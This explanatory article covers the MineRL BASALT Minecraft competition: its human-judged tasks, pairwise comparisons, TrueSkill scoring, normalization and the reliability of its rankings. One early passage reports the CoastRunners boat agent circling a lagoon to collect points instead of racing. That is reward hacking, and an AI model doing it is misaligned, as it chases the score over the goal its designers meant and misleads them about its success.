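# Human judgment as the scoring method in the MineRL BASALT competition

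## Why BASALT used human judges and how a comparison was made

MineRL BASALT (the MineRL Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) was a machine-learning competition in the video game Minecraft. It ran in 2021 and 2022 at NeurIPS, one of the main annual machine-learning conferences. Teams built agents, programs that play Minecraft from the screen image, and entered one for each of four tasks. People, rather than a program, judged the agents by watching videos of two agents attempting the same task and saying which had done better. The TrueSkill rating system turned thousands of these answers into scores.

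The project began at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at UC Berkeley. CHAI's *NeurIPS MineRL BASALT Competition Launches* (2021) names seven CHAI members who took part, including Rohin Shah, the lead organizer, and Stuart Russell, the group's director. The other organizers came from OpenAI, Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Eastern Finland and AIcrowd, a company that hosts such contests. In *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, their review of the second year, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) counted 37 teams and 271 submissions in 2021, and 63 teams and 504 submissions in 2022.

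### The four tasks

Each task was defined by a short paragraph of English. The tasks were the same in both years apart from small changes in wording, and the table uses the 2022 version.

| Task | What the agent had to do | Where it started | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Find a cave and stop inside it, without digging down from the surface | Plains | 3 minutes |
| MakeWaterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall, then take a scenic picture of it | Mountains, with a water bucket, cobblestone and stone tools | 5 minutes |
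| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Build a pen with a gate next to a village house and get at least two animals of one kind into it, without harming the village | A village, with fences, gates and food that attracts animals | 5 minutes |
| BuildVillageHouse | Build a new house in the style of the village, without harming the village, then give a brief tour of it | A village, with building materials for different climates | 12 minutes |

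Minecraft has no camera, so the organizers treated the agent's view at one chosen moment as its photograph. The agent marked that moment by throwing a snowball in 2021 and by pressing the Escape key in 2022. Either action also ended the attempt.

Anyone who has played Minecraft understands these descriptions immediately, but terms like "beautiful", "scenic" and "in the style of the village" are much harder to express in code. The organizers chose the tasks for this reason.

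### Why people had to judge

Many game-playing agents learn by reinforcement learning. The agent tries different actions, code called a reward function gives its behavior a numerical score, and training makes the agent more likely to repeat behavior that scored higher. This works as long as the score reflects what the programmer wants; otherwise, the agent learns behavior that scores well but isn't what the programmer intended.

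OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the points would reflect good racing and trained the agent to collect them. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to their reappearance. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players without having to finish the course.

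Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, blamed how training uses a reward function. Training treats the function as the complete definition of correct behavior in every possible situation, but it is one piece of evidence, possibly flawed, about what the designer wanted. They hoped to promote methods that use other evidence, such as demonstrations of the task or a person's preference between two attempts. These methods are usually called learning from human feedback.

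Testing such methods required tasks whose goal an agent could not learn in some easier way. Existing benchmarks were poor for this. In many Atari games, an agent that does anything other than play properly gets stuck or dies, so it can learn the goal from the game itself, and agents driven only by curiosity score well. In Minecraft, players build, explore, farm and fight as they please, so an agent cannot infer from the game world that its goal is, for example, to make a waterfall.

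Shah explained in the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly digest of AI alignment research, why hard-to-specify tasks need human judges. Suppose somebody writes a program that accurately scores attempts at MakeWaterfall. A team could use its output as the reward during training, and the task would no longer test whether an agent can learn what people want without a reward function. So if nobody can write a reward function for a task, nobody can write an accurate automatic scorer for it either, and people have to do the scoring. In the proposal, Shah and colleagues called human evaluation an "unavoidable evil", because almost any other measure would need the formal specification that the tasks were meant to lack.

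A reader of the newsletter objected in the comments that this went too far, because a program could score some parts of a task. The reader argued that finding water is easy to check automatically and that only the beauty of the final waterfall needs a human judge. The same reader later described the tasks as partially automatable.

Shah agreed that this was possible in Minecraft, but said the organizers had set out to make environments where automatic evaluation would not work. He conceded that they could have written a scorer that used the game's internal state, which AIcrowd explained on the 2021 competition page as facts like the distance to the nearest tree or the blocks around the agent. The rules barred teams from using this data, so they could not have trained on it. According to Shah, the organizers considered writing such a scorer, but did not like the tasks they came up with as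 much.

This weakens the argument as first stated. An automatic scorer doubles as a reward function only if the people training the agent can run it, and the organizers could have scored agents using game data hidden from participants. Human judging was therefore a consequence of the tasks they preferred, not a requirement for every possible task. That preference is easy to defend for the four tasks they chose. Game data could show that an agent had poured out a bucket of water but not that the view was scenic, and someone would still have to decide how much a good view should count against a feeble waterfall. With automatic checks on the parts, whoever wrote the formula would have made that decision, which is most of the difficulty.

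One practical consequence of using human judges was that BASALT needed few rules. Teams could use any method, including hand-written scripts, as long as they did not read the game's internal state or exceed the limits on computing and human help. MineRL Diamond, a sister contest with a written reward function for obtaining a diamond, had to restrict methods so that teams did not build in their own knowledge of the game. In BASALT, anything that impressed the judges counted as progress. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported that participants asked barely any questions about the rules.

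The judges' opinions also defined success. In the proposal, Shah and colleagues accepted that judges might miss things the organizers cared about or overvalue things that hardly mattered. They did not see this as a serious problem for a contest, since teams were supposed to aim for the judges' approval rather than the organizers'. They added that a real application would require checking that the judges' opinions tracked real value. By 2022 the organizers defined even human-level performance this way. AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* lists a $100,000 award for reaching it on at least three of the four tasks, which meant that judges had to prefer the agent's attempts to human demonstrations at least half the time.

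### One comparison from start to finish

Judges compared videos in pairs instead of giving each one a mark out of ten. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), which released the 2022 comparisons as a dataset, explains why. Most agents completed only part of a task, and it is easier to say which of two half-built animal pens is better than to mark each on its own and keep the marks consistent across agents.

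Before any judging, the organizers ran each submitted agent in Minecraft worlds held back for testing. A number called the seed fixes everything about a generated world, so the organizers could put every agent in the same places. They generated the test worlds the same way as the training worlds but with different seeds. For the animal-pen task, they also made sure suitable animals lived near the village, since the game's snowy regions have none. In 2022 they also recorded play in the same worlds by two expert humans and an agent that pressed buttons at random.

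Each run produced a video. In 2021 most agents played from a very low-resolution image, which judges would have struggled to see clearly. The organizers therefore rendered the game at normal resolution for the recording and shrank the image before passing it to the agent.

When a judge opened a web page to compare agents in 2022, the server picked one of the four tasks at random. It then picked two agents, favoring pairs whose result would most reduce the uncertainty in the TrueSkill ratings. The judge saw videos of the two agents side by side. Both videos always came from the same seed, so neither agent could win because of a better starting location.

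Above the videos, the judge could read the task description that the players had received and open examples of good attempts, with notes on why they were good. Shah and colleagues had planned from the start to include such examples, to make the judges' standards more consistent. The instructions and questions referred to "players" throughout, which was accurate because some of the videos showed people.

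Below the videos came the questions. For MakeWaterfall the judge first ticked boxes for each player separately:

- Had the player made a waterfall?
- Was a player-built waterfall in view when the recording stopped?

The waterfall was described as player-built because natural waterfalls occur in the game's mountains. In 2021, the behavioral cloning baseline, the organizers' reference agent that copied recorded human play, had learned to walk up to waterfalls but usually didn't make any.

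The judge then compared the players on four points, choosing the left player, the right player, a draw or "not applicable" each time:

- Who moved more efficiently?
- Who chose a better location for the waterfall?
- Who took the better picture?
- Who seemed more human-like, as opposed to a bot?

Finally, the judge said whether the left or right player was better overall, or called a draw. The 2022 form also required a written justification of at least 100 characters.

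Judges gave an overall verdict directly, without adding up their answers to the earlier questions. The instructions described those questions only as ones that might help the judge decide, so a judge could prefer the left player's location and picture and still choose the player on the right overall. The verdicts were used for the ranking, while the detailed answers served mainly to explain it, because Shah and colleagues had worried that a team with a low score would not know what had gone wrong. They admitted that the answers would only partly help, since judges might also react to things that no question covered.

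In the *BEDD* paper, Milani and colleagues printed a random sample of the judges' justifications, including one for MakeWaterfall. The judge wrote that the left player could not even get up the side of a mountain. The right player had not finished the task either, but the judge chose it because it seemed to know how to move around. A simple test of success would have given both players a zero.

The form had some flaws. If neither player built a waterfall, the judge had to answer "draw" on location, so a draw could mean two equally good sites or no waterfall. Anyone reusing those answers needs to check them against the tick boxes. The 2022 form also still told judges that players took the picture by throwing a snowball, although agents that year pressed Escape. This didn't affect the second tick-box question, which asked only about what the player was looking at when the video ended. But on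 the question about the better picture, a judge who took the form literally might have waited for a snowball and decided that neither player had taken a picture.

The forms for the other tasks followed the same pattern with different questions. For BuildVillageHouse, judges ticked a box if a player had harmed the village, then compared the houses on location, choice of blocks, leftover blocks, match with the local style, looks, and resemblance to a house. The CreateVillageAnimalPen form had more factual checks, such as whether the pen held at least two animals of the same type. All four forms included the question about human-likeness. In 2021, judges had compared agents on human-likeness alone in a separate exercise to decide a prize for the most human-like entry.

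### Who the judges were

The 2021 contest had two rounds of judging. Visitors to the competition website, including the participants themselves, supplied the comparisons for a public leaderboard. The plan was then to send the top 50 agents to paid contractors who were not competing, which AIcrowd said would protect the results that decided the prizes from sabotage and noise. The pool of contractors was small. In the acknowledgments of the 2021 retrospective, Shah and colleagues thank eight people for the thousands of comparisons behind the final ranking, so each judge must have made at least a few hundred on average.

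In 2022 the organizers moved the judging to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online jobs for pay. To qualify, a worker needed at least 10,000 completed jobs and an acceptance rate of at least 99 percent, meaning that earlier customers had almost never rejected their work. These thresholds screened for reliability but not for knowledge of Minecraft, so the organizers added a quiz on basics of the game, such as what a bed is for, which creatures can hurt a player, and what people can eat. Workers ticked all the options that applied and passed if they got at least 65 percent of the boxes right, including those they correctly left empty. This was a low bar, since someone flipping a coin for every box would expect to get half of them right. The quiz would keep out many people who had never played, but it could not identify workers who were good at judging waterfalls.

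The written justifications did more to filter out careless answers. Careless clicking is hard to detect, but workers also had to write something in the text box. The organizers read the justifications and removed answers with duplicated or irrelevant text. This eliminated 417 answers, about 12 percent of the total, and left 3,049 from 65 workers. Milani and colleagues found that the justifications helped substantially with the filtering and recommended them for future contests. A careful judge with unusual taste would still pass this check, which is appropriate because the contest uses the judges' taste as its standard.

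The larger pool also reduced the influence of individual judges. About ten workers gave more than 100 answers each, and the busiest one gave about 10 percent of the total. With only eight judges in 2021, even an equal split would have given each judge 12.5 percent.

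## Turning comparisons into scores with TrueSkill

The organizers used TrueSkill to turn the judges' answers into a ranking. Microsoft built this rating system to match players of similar ability on Xbox Live, its online gaming service. Counting wins would have been a poor way to rank the agents because they faced different opponents, and a win over a strong agent means more than a win over a weak one.

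### How TrueSkill models a match

In *TrueSkill* (2006), Herbrich, Minka and Graepel treat a player's skill as a number that nobody can observe directly. The system represents its estimate as a bell curve, where the mean μ is the best guess and the standard deviation σ measures the uncertainty around it.

Players don't do equally well every time, so TrueSkill models a player's performance in each match as their skill plus random noise with a standard deviation of β. In BASALT, this noise has to account for everything that varies between comparisons, such as an agent getting stuck in one world or a judge having unusual taste.

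The player with the higher performance wins if the two performances differ by more than a draw margin, ε. Otherwise, the match is a draw.

After each match, TrueSkill works backwards from the result to the skills that probably produced it. The exact answer is no longer a bell curve, so the system replaces it with a bell curve that closely approximates it and uses that as the starting point for the next match. When agent 1 beats agent 2, the calculation is:

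- c = √(2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²)
- t = (μ₁ − μ₂)/c and e = ε/c
- v = φ(t − e)/Φ(t − e)
- w = v(v + t − e)
- new μ₁ = μ₁ + (σ₁²/c)v
- new μ₂ = μ₂ − (σ₂²/c)v
- new σᵢ² = σᵢ²(1 − (σᵢ²/c²)w), for each agent i

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. How far the means move depends on v, which is close to zero if the winner was the clear favorite and large if the result was an upset. Each agent's shift is also proportional to its own σ², so a new agent's rating changes quickly and an established one's changes slowly. Because w is always between 0 and 1, any result reduces the uncertainty about both agents.

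A draw uses the same update lines with different values of v and w:

- v = [φ(e + t) − φ(e − t)]/[Φ(e − t) − Φ(−e − t)]
- w = v² + [(e − t)φ(e − t) + (e + t)φ(e + t)]/[Φ(e − t) − Φ(−e − t)]

If agent 1 had the higher rating, v is negative. Agent 1's mean falls and agent 2's rises, because a draw is a worse result than expected for the higher-rated agent.

### An example with numbers

The BASALT papers do not give the values of β and ε or the starting ratings. The *BEDD* paper refers readers to the evaluation server's code. The example below therefore uses standard defaults, which may differ from BASALT's settings. On Xbox Live, every player started with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, or about 8.33, and β was half of σ, or about 4.17. The Python package TrueSkill adds a default draw probability of 10 percent, which makes ε about 0.74.

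Suppose agents A, B and C are all new. A beats B, and then C beats A.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.0 (σ = 8.33) | 25.0 (σ = 8.33) | 25.0 (σ = 8.33) |
| After A beats B | 29.4 (σ = 7.17) | 20.6 (σ = 7.17) | 25.0 (σ = 8.33) |
| After C beats A | 25.0 (σ = 6.26) | 20.6 (σ = 7.17) | 31.0 (σ = 6.87) |

For the first match, c is 13.18, t is 0 and e is 0.056, which gives v = 0.834. Each mean therefore moves by (69.4/13.18) × 0.834, or about 4.4 points. In the second match, C gains 6.0 points for beating a higher-rated opponent, but A loses only 4.4 because A's σ was already smaller than C's. After one win and one loss, A is back at about 25, but with a smaller σ than at the start.

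If A and B had drawn their first match, both means would have stayed at 25 and both uncertainties would have dropped to 6.46, which is lower than after a win. The draw margin is so narrow that a draw means the two performances were almost equal, while a win could be by any amount.

The draw margin matters more for BASALT than for most games, because judges called a draw in 37 percent of the 2022 comparisons. Herbrich and colleagues set ε from the observed share of draws when they tested their system. Doing the same with the 2022 figure gives an ε of about 2.9, and A would then gain about 5.0 points from its first win instead of 4.4.

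By default, TrueSkill also adds a little to each player's uncertainty before each match, because human players' skill changes over time. BASALT's agents stayed the same throughout the judging, so they didn't need this adjustment, but the organizers seem to have left it on. Shah and colleagues reported that the σ of an individual agent in 2021 was typically about 0.7. With default settings and the 80 percent draw rate that Milani and colleagues gave for that year, σ stops falling at about 0.7, because each match then removes only as much uncertainty as the adjustment adds. The agreement could be a coincidence. If it isn't, more comparisons would not have lowered the reported uncertainty, even though the ratings would have rested on more evidence.

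### Choosing which agents to compare

Having a judge compare an expert human with an agent that presses random buttons provides almost no information, since the result is obvious in advance. A comparison between two agents with similar ratings is more useful because either could win. In the proposal, Shah and colleagues planned to choose the matches with the largest expected information gain and to continue until the ranking was reasonably stable. The 2022 server was designed with the same aim.

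The papers state this aim but not the formula. Xbox Live pairs players by a match quality score, which is the chance of a draw relative to the highest possible chance:

q = √(2β²/c²) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2c²))

Herbrich and colleagues point out that close matches are the fairest for players and the most informative for the system. This is right about the gap between two ratings, but match quality, q, also falls when the ratings are uncertain. Under the default settings, two new agents have a q of only 0.45. Two equally rated agents with a σ of 0.7 have a q of 0.99, although a win would move each mean by just 0.07 points. A server that only maximized q would have kept assigning judges to agents whose ratings had settled, so BASALT would have needed a rule that favored agents with uncertain ratings.

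The organizers also planned to eliminate weak agents early. AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022* describes a first round of TrueSkill evaluation with up to 50 teams and a second with the top 20.

### Why each task had its own ratings

TrueSkill gives each player a single skill rating, but teams submitted a separate agent for each task. Shah and colleagues expected a team's agents to vary a lot in quality, so they ran TrueSkill separately for each of the four tasks. The 2021 results justified this, because the top three teams, KAIROS, obsidian and NotYourRL, each had the best score on a different task. A single rating would have hidden these differences and would also have depended on which tasks came up when a team's agents met their strongest opponents.

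The disadvantage of ranking each task separately is that judgments about waterfalls can't be used to rank agents on building houses, so the organizers needed enough comparisons for four rankings. In 2022 they collected between 682 and 914 per task.

TrueSkill can also score separate aspects of one task. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, the members of KAIROS, compared four types of agent in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (2021). They built their own website, where people watched two videos and answered three questions, and calculated separate TrueSkill ratings for each question on each task.

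### Elo and marks for single agents

In the *BEDD* paper, Milani and colleagues compare TrueSkill with Elo, the rating system used in chess. Under Elo, the winner gains exactly as many points as the loser gives up, and the number depends on how surprising the result was. Elo doesn't track uncertainty, so it can't move a new agent's rating faster than an established one's, as TrueSkill did with C and A in the example. It also handles only two players at a time, while TrueSkill can use a ranking of several. Milani and colleagues suggest that ranking several agents at once could make judging cheaper, although BASALT only showed judges two videos at a time.

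Tracking uncertainty was the more important advantage, because the server needed the uncertainties to choose pairs. But Glicko, an earlier rating system by Mark Glickman, also tracks the uncertainty of each player's rating.

Herbrich and colleagues tested Elo and TrueSkill on matches from a trial version of the video game Halo 2. In one-against-one matches, Elo predicted the wrong winner 33.2 percent of the time and TrueSkill 32.4 percent, which is almost the same. They then took the fifth of the matches that each system rated most even and had the other system predict the winners. Elo was wrong on 40.6 percent of TrueSkill's selection, while TrueSkill was wrong on only 30.8 percent of Elo's. TrueSkill was therefore better at recognizing close matches, which is useful for choosing pairs.

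Milani and colleagues also considered scoring each agent alone, but rejected this because half-finished attempts are hard to mark consistently. Machine translation is one place to test this argument, because translation quality is also hard to define.

The annual machine translation conference WMT runs a contest in which people evaluate competing systems. Judges used to rank several translations of the same sentence, and from 2014 the organizers used TrueSkill to turn these rankings into scores. Keisuke Sakaguchi, Matt Post and Benjamin Van Durme had found that TrueSkill predicted judges' choices more accurately than other recent methods. It could also save work by concentrating comparisons on closely matched systems, much as BASALT's server did.

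WMT switched to direct assessment in 2017, after a trial the year before. Judges saw one translation at a time and marked it from 0 to 100 for how well it expressed the intended meaning. These marks indicate how good a translation is, not just whether it is better than another. To correct for harsh and generous judges, the organizers rescaled each judge's marks using that judge's average and spread. They also included deliberately damaged translations to catch judges who weren't paying attention.

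So judges can mark attempts individually even when nobody can define quality precisely, but correcting for how strictly each judge marks requires many marks from that judge. WMT's judges marked short texts in batches of about 100. BASALT's videos could last up to 12 minutes, and the 2022 judges gave an average of 47 answers each, or about 12 per task, which is not much evidence of how strictly someone marks houses, for example. Milani and colleagues' argument is therefore a good practical reason for BASALT to use comparisons, but it does not rule out individual marks in general.

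In 2022, BASALT used individual scores for a temporary leaderboard, on a scale where 5 meant human level. According to AIcrowd, the leaderboard gave only a rough ordering during the contest and did not count toward the final result.

### Combining the four tasks

To pick a winner, the organizers had to combine each team's four ratings. Shah and colleagues originally planned to rescale each task's ratings to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then average them. This stops a task with widely spread ratings from dominating the result. But if all the agents behave almost identically on a task, the rescaling turns tiny, random differences into large ones. The organizers therefore changed the formula for the normalized score to:

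(x − μ)/max(σ, 1)

In this formula, x is an agent's TrueSkill mean on one task. Here μ and σ are the average and spread of all the agents' means on that task, not the uncertainty about one agent. If the spread is less than 1, the organizers divide by 1 instead. An agent's final score is the average of its four normalized scores.

This floor determined the outcome of the 2021 contest. Dividing a task's ratings by their own spread would give scores with a spread of 1. Across all eleven rows of the 2021 table, including the baseline, the published scores have a spread of 1 for MakeWaterfall, but only about 0.55 for FindCave, 0.75 for CreateVillageAnimalPen and 0.09 for BuildVillageHouse, so the floor must have applied to those three tasks. Dividing each column by its own spread gives the scores without the floor. The last column below uses this calculation, based on the rounded published scores.

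| Team | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | AnimalPen | House | Published average | Average without the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| obsidian | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 1.28 |
| NotYourRL | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| mina | 0.80 | −0.71 | −0.08 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

KAIROS won because it scored 2.81 on MakeWaterfall, though it was about average on the other three tasks. Without the floor, obsidian would have won easily and KAIROS would have come fourth, behind mina.

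The floor is easy to defend for BuildVillageHouse. Shah and colleagues wrote that nobody made much progress on the task and that all the agents got roughly similar scores. The best and worst were only 0.30 points apart, less than half the typical uncertainty of a single rating. On TrueSkill's default scale, an agent with a 0.30 lead outperforms the other in about 52 percent of matches. Without the floor, mina's 0.18 on this task would have become 1.97, and mina would have been heavily rewarded for what was probably luck.

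The case is weaker for the other two tasks. On FindCave, for example, Shah and colleagues said the top agents clearly outperformed the baseline. If the organizers had kept the floor for BuildVillageHouse but divided the FindCave and animal-pen scores by their own spreads, obsidian would have scored 0.91, NotYourRL 0.77 and KAIROS 0.63.

The exact value of the floor also mattered, because KAIROS finishes first only if the floor is above about 0.91. The choice of 1 was arbitrary, since the size of a TrueSkill point depends on the system's settings. If the starting values and noise had been ten times as large, the same answers would have produced ratings ten times as far apart, and the floor would have affected only BuildVillageHouse, and only slightly. A floor tied to the uncertainty of the ratings would have avoided this problem.

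### Why scores depend on the other agents

Comparisons show only the differences between agents. Adding 10 points to every rating would not change any prediction, so a rating has no meaning outside the group that produced it. Normalizing makes scores depend even more on the group, because it measures each agent against the group's average and spread.

As a result, scores from different years are not comparable. GoUp, the 2022 winner, averaged 0.73, close to KAIROS's 0.67 the year before, although Milani and colleagues reported that agents had improved. The two human experts in the 2022 group, who scored 2.43 and 2.17, raised the group's average so much that eight of the eleven teams in the published table had negative scores.

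The 2022 paper also reports GoUp's result inconsistently. Its text gives an overall score of 2.09, but its table gives an average of 0.73. An appendix describes the final score as the sum of the four task scores, which would be 2.91, so 2.09 is neither the sum nor the average. The *BEDD* paper repeats 0.73. Adding instead of averaging would not change the ranking, because it multiplies every team's score by four.

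Even within one year, a new entrant can change the order of two existing teams. Suppose a twelfth agent had joined the 2021 contest, matching KAIROS on MakeWaterfall and scoring 0 on everything else, and that the other agents' ratings had stayed the same. The spread on MakeWaterfall would have grown by about a quarter, lowering KAIROS's score on that task from 2.81 to 2.06. KAIROS's average would then have been 0.48, and it would have lost first place to obsidian, at 0.55, even though no judge had changed an answer about either team.

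## What the rankings could and could not distinguish

Before the first contest, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) listed four weaknesses of human judging in their proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*. The table compares their expectations with what happened.

| Weakness | What the organizers expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Replicability | A rerun would give similar scores, though not identical ones | Nobody reported a rerun, and the top three teams of 2021 were too close to order reliably |
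| Bias | Judges might miss what mattered or overvalue what didn't, but this was harmless in a contest | Nobody measured it |
| Explanations | A low score would not show what went wrong, so judges would answer extra questions | The extra questions identified some specific failures |
| Variance | Judges' answers would be noisy, but example videos and many comparisons would compensate | Judges called a draw in 80 percent of comparisons in 2021 and 37 percent in 2022 |

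### How close the top teams were

The top three teams of 2021 scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and the fourth scored 0.05. Shah and colleagues reported a typical TrueSkill uncertainty of 0.7 for one agent on one task. The uncertainty of a team's final score follows from this:

- Normalizing divides each rating by at least 1, so a normalized score on one task has an uncertainty of at most 0.7.
- The final score is an average over four tasks. If the errors are independent, its uncertainty is at most 0.7/√4, or 0.35.
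- The difference between two teams then has an uncertainty of at most √(0.35² + 0.35²), or about 0.5.

KAIROS finished only 0.12 ahead of third-placed NotYourRL. If the errors follow a bell curve with this uncertainty, there is about a 40 percent chance that NotYourRL was really the better team. Shah and colleagues conceded that a rerun could plausibly reorder the top three. AIcrowd's *Problem Statements* lists prizes of $5,000 for first place and $2,000 for third.

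Shah and colleagues also described the gap between the top three teams and the rest as large. The gap between third and fourth place was 0.50, which was large compared with the gaps among the top three but about the same as the uncertainty. That leaves roughly a 16 percent chance that the fourth-place team, mina, was better than third-place NotYourRL.

The figure of 0.5 may be too high, since TrueSkill's adjustment for changing skill may have kept the reported uncertainties from falling any further.

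TrueSkill's uncertainty estimate could also be too low, because TrueSkill treats every comparison as a new performance by both agents, while judges saw the same recordings repeatedly. In 2022, Milani and colleagues used ten test worlds per task, and the average agent took part in 80 to 108 comparisons per task. With one recording per world, each recording came up about eight to eleven times. More comparisons of the same ten recordings give a more precise estimate of how judges rate those recordings, but not of how the agent would do in another world.

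### The nearest thing to a rerun

To prevent cheating, the organizers retrained the top 2021 agents from the teams' code and found that they behaved much like the originals. This showed that the agents were reproducible, but it did not test the judging.

KAIROS's own experiment comes closer. In *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*, the team collected 268 comparisons from seven judges. The four contestants included the "hybrid" agent that won the competition and a behavioral cloning agent much like the organizers' baseline. The table shows how far ahead KAIROS's agent was in each evaluation. The two columns use different scales, so only the pattern is comparable.

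| Task | Lead over the baseline in the competition (normalized score) | Lead over behavioral cloning in KAIROS's test (TrueSkill points) |
|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 0.03 | 0.8 ± 1.7 |
| MakeWaterfall | 3.24 | 11.4 ± 2.5 |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 0.19 | 4.6 ± 2.4 |
| BuildVillageHouse | 0.06 | 4.0 ± 2.5 |

Both groups of judges gave KAIROS's agent a huge advantage on the waterfall task and almost none on the cave task. On the other two tasks, KAIROS's judges gave it a moderate lead that hardly appeared in the competition. The discrepancy could be chance, since those leads are less than twice their uncertainty. The videos also differed, because KAIROS enlarged the agents' blurry 64-by-64-pixel images instead of recording the game at normal resolution. Human judging therefore seems to reproduce large differences well, but not small ones.

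KAIROS also compared its hybrid agent, which used navigation learned from people, with an "engineered" version that explored at random. The team reported that the hybrid's average rating was 5.3 percent higher, but percentage differences are not meaningful on this scale because it has no natural zero. The hybrid led by 1.3 points, with an uncertainty of about 1.0 if the errors on the four tasks were independent, which is weak evidence that the learned navigation helped.

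### Why judges called fewer draws in 2022

Milani and colleagues put the draw rate for 2021 at 80 percent, which means judges picked a winner in only one comparison in five. In 2022 the rate was 28 percent for FindCave, 31 percent for MakeWaterfall and 44 percent for each of the two village tasks. The organizers collected extra comparisons for the village tasks to make up for their higher draw rate.

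Better agents may be one reason there were fewer draws in 2022, since two agents that both get stuck immediately are hard to tell apart. Teams in 2022 could start from VPT, a model OpenAI had trained on videos of people playing Minecraft. Milani and colleagues observed that all the 2022 agents could get around the world and differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. Draws were more common on the village tasks, which fits this explanation because most agents still couldn't build much.

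The judges had also changed, from a few contractors to 65 Mechanical Turk workers, and Milani and colleagues acknowledged that this might account for the difference. Contractors and online workers may differ in how readily they call a draw. Showing some of the 2021 videos to the 2022 judges would have helped separate the effect of changing judges from the improvement in the agents.

A third cause is that the 2022 pool included two expert humans and an agent that pressed random buttons, all easy to tell apart from a typical entry. If the server had chosen evenly among the 17 contestants, 33 percent of comparisons would have involved at least one of these three. The actual selection seems to have been fairly even, since six contestants that the organizers later analyzed in detail met each other 394 times, compared with about 336 expected. Even if judges never called a draw in that third of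 the comparisons, the draw rate in the rest would have been about 56 percent. The three new contestants therefore explain less than half of the fall in the draw rate from 80 to 37 percent.

Milani and colleagues wrote that the lower draw rate, whatever its cause, supported their method of judging. But fewer draws only mean that judges were more decisive, and a judge who chose left or right by flipping a coin would never call a draw either.

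A better test would be whether two judges who watch the same pair of videos choose the same winner. Neither retrospective reports this, nor does the *BEDD* paper, so nobody can tell how much of the noise came from the judges and how much from agents doing better in some worlds than in others. *MCU* (2023), a framework for evaluating Minecraft agents, measures how closely people's scores for the same attempt matched. The BASALT organizers could have measured agreement too, by sending a few hundred pairs to several judges each.

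### Humans and a random agent as reference points

The two humans and the random agent provided a rougher check on the judges, because the organizers knew in advance where these three should finish. The table gives their 2022 scores, along with those of the top two teams and the behavioral cloning baseline.

| Task | Human 2 | Human 1 | GoUp | UniTeam | Baseline | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
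| FindCave | 2.52 | 1.94 | 0.31 | 0.56 | −0.43 | −1.80 |
| MakeWaterfall | 2.42 | 1.94 | 1.21 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −1.29 |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 2.46 | 2.52 | 0.28 | 0.02 | −0.19 | −1.14 |
| BuildVillageHouse | 2.34 | 2.28 | 1.11 | 0.04 | −0.42 | −1.16 |
| Average | 2.43 | 2.17 | 0.73 | 0.13 | −0.32 | −1.35 |

On every task, the humans came first and the random agent last. GoUp was well ahead of the other teams, but its lead over the baseline was only about as large as the baseline's lead over the random agent, and the humans' lead over GoUp was larger.

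The ranking is much less informative about the other teams. Eight of the 11 teams in the published table scored between −0.15 and −0.38, and the baseline fell in the middle of that group. Milani and colleagues reported that 11 teams beat the baselines in 2022 and 10 did in 2021. On the published leaderboards, only eight teams in 2022 and seven in 2021 had a higher average than the behavioral cloning baseline. The reported figures equal the number of teams listed each year, so Milani and colleagues may have counted every listed team.

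The meaning of "human level" also depends on which people played. The two experts co-wrote the *BEDD* paper, so they knew the tasks unusually well. KAIROS's test instead used recordings from the competition's training data, made by players of varying skill who did not always finish the task. On MakeWaterfall, the hybrid agent scored higher than these players on all three of the judges' questions.

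Only the agent's lead on speed was clear, at 10.0 points with an uncertainty of 2.5. The players were slower because they took longer to choose a spot and end the attempt. The agent led by 2.1 points on who did the task best and by 0.4 on human-likeness, each with an uncertainty of 2.1. Still, an agent that roughly matched those players might have lost badly to the two experts. AIcrowd's published rules for the $100,000 award required a comparison with "human demonstrations" but did not specify how good the demonstrators had to be.

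### What the detailed questions added

In the *BEDD* paper, Milani and colleagues analyzed the answers to the detailed questions for the six contestants in the table above. No program beat the humans on any question.

On MakeWaterfall, GoUp created waterfalls at a rate close to the humans', but it did much worse on everything else, including choosing a location and taking a picture. On a pass-or-fail test of whether the agent made a waterfall, it would have scored almost as well as a person. In their overall verdicts, the judges placed it well below the humans but above every other team.

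On FindCave, the answers suggested that GoUp was reasonably good at searching and reaching areas likely to have caves but struggled to find the caves themselves. Milani and colleagues suspected that its cave detector was at fault. GoUp had trained that detector on 10,000 labeled images, more than it used to recognize animals or mountaintops, so a team could learn from this result that a component with plenty of data still needed work.

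These findings rest on 394 comparisons among six contestants across four tasks, so each contestant appeared in only about 33 comparisons per task. That is enough to show a large gap between GoUp's pictures and a human's, but not to rank similar agents on each question.

Answers to the question about harm need careful interpretation, because an agent that presses random buttons rarely damages a village and can therefore do well on it. Milani and colleagues recommended checking future judges by whether the random agent does badly on every question except that one.

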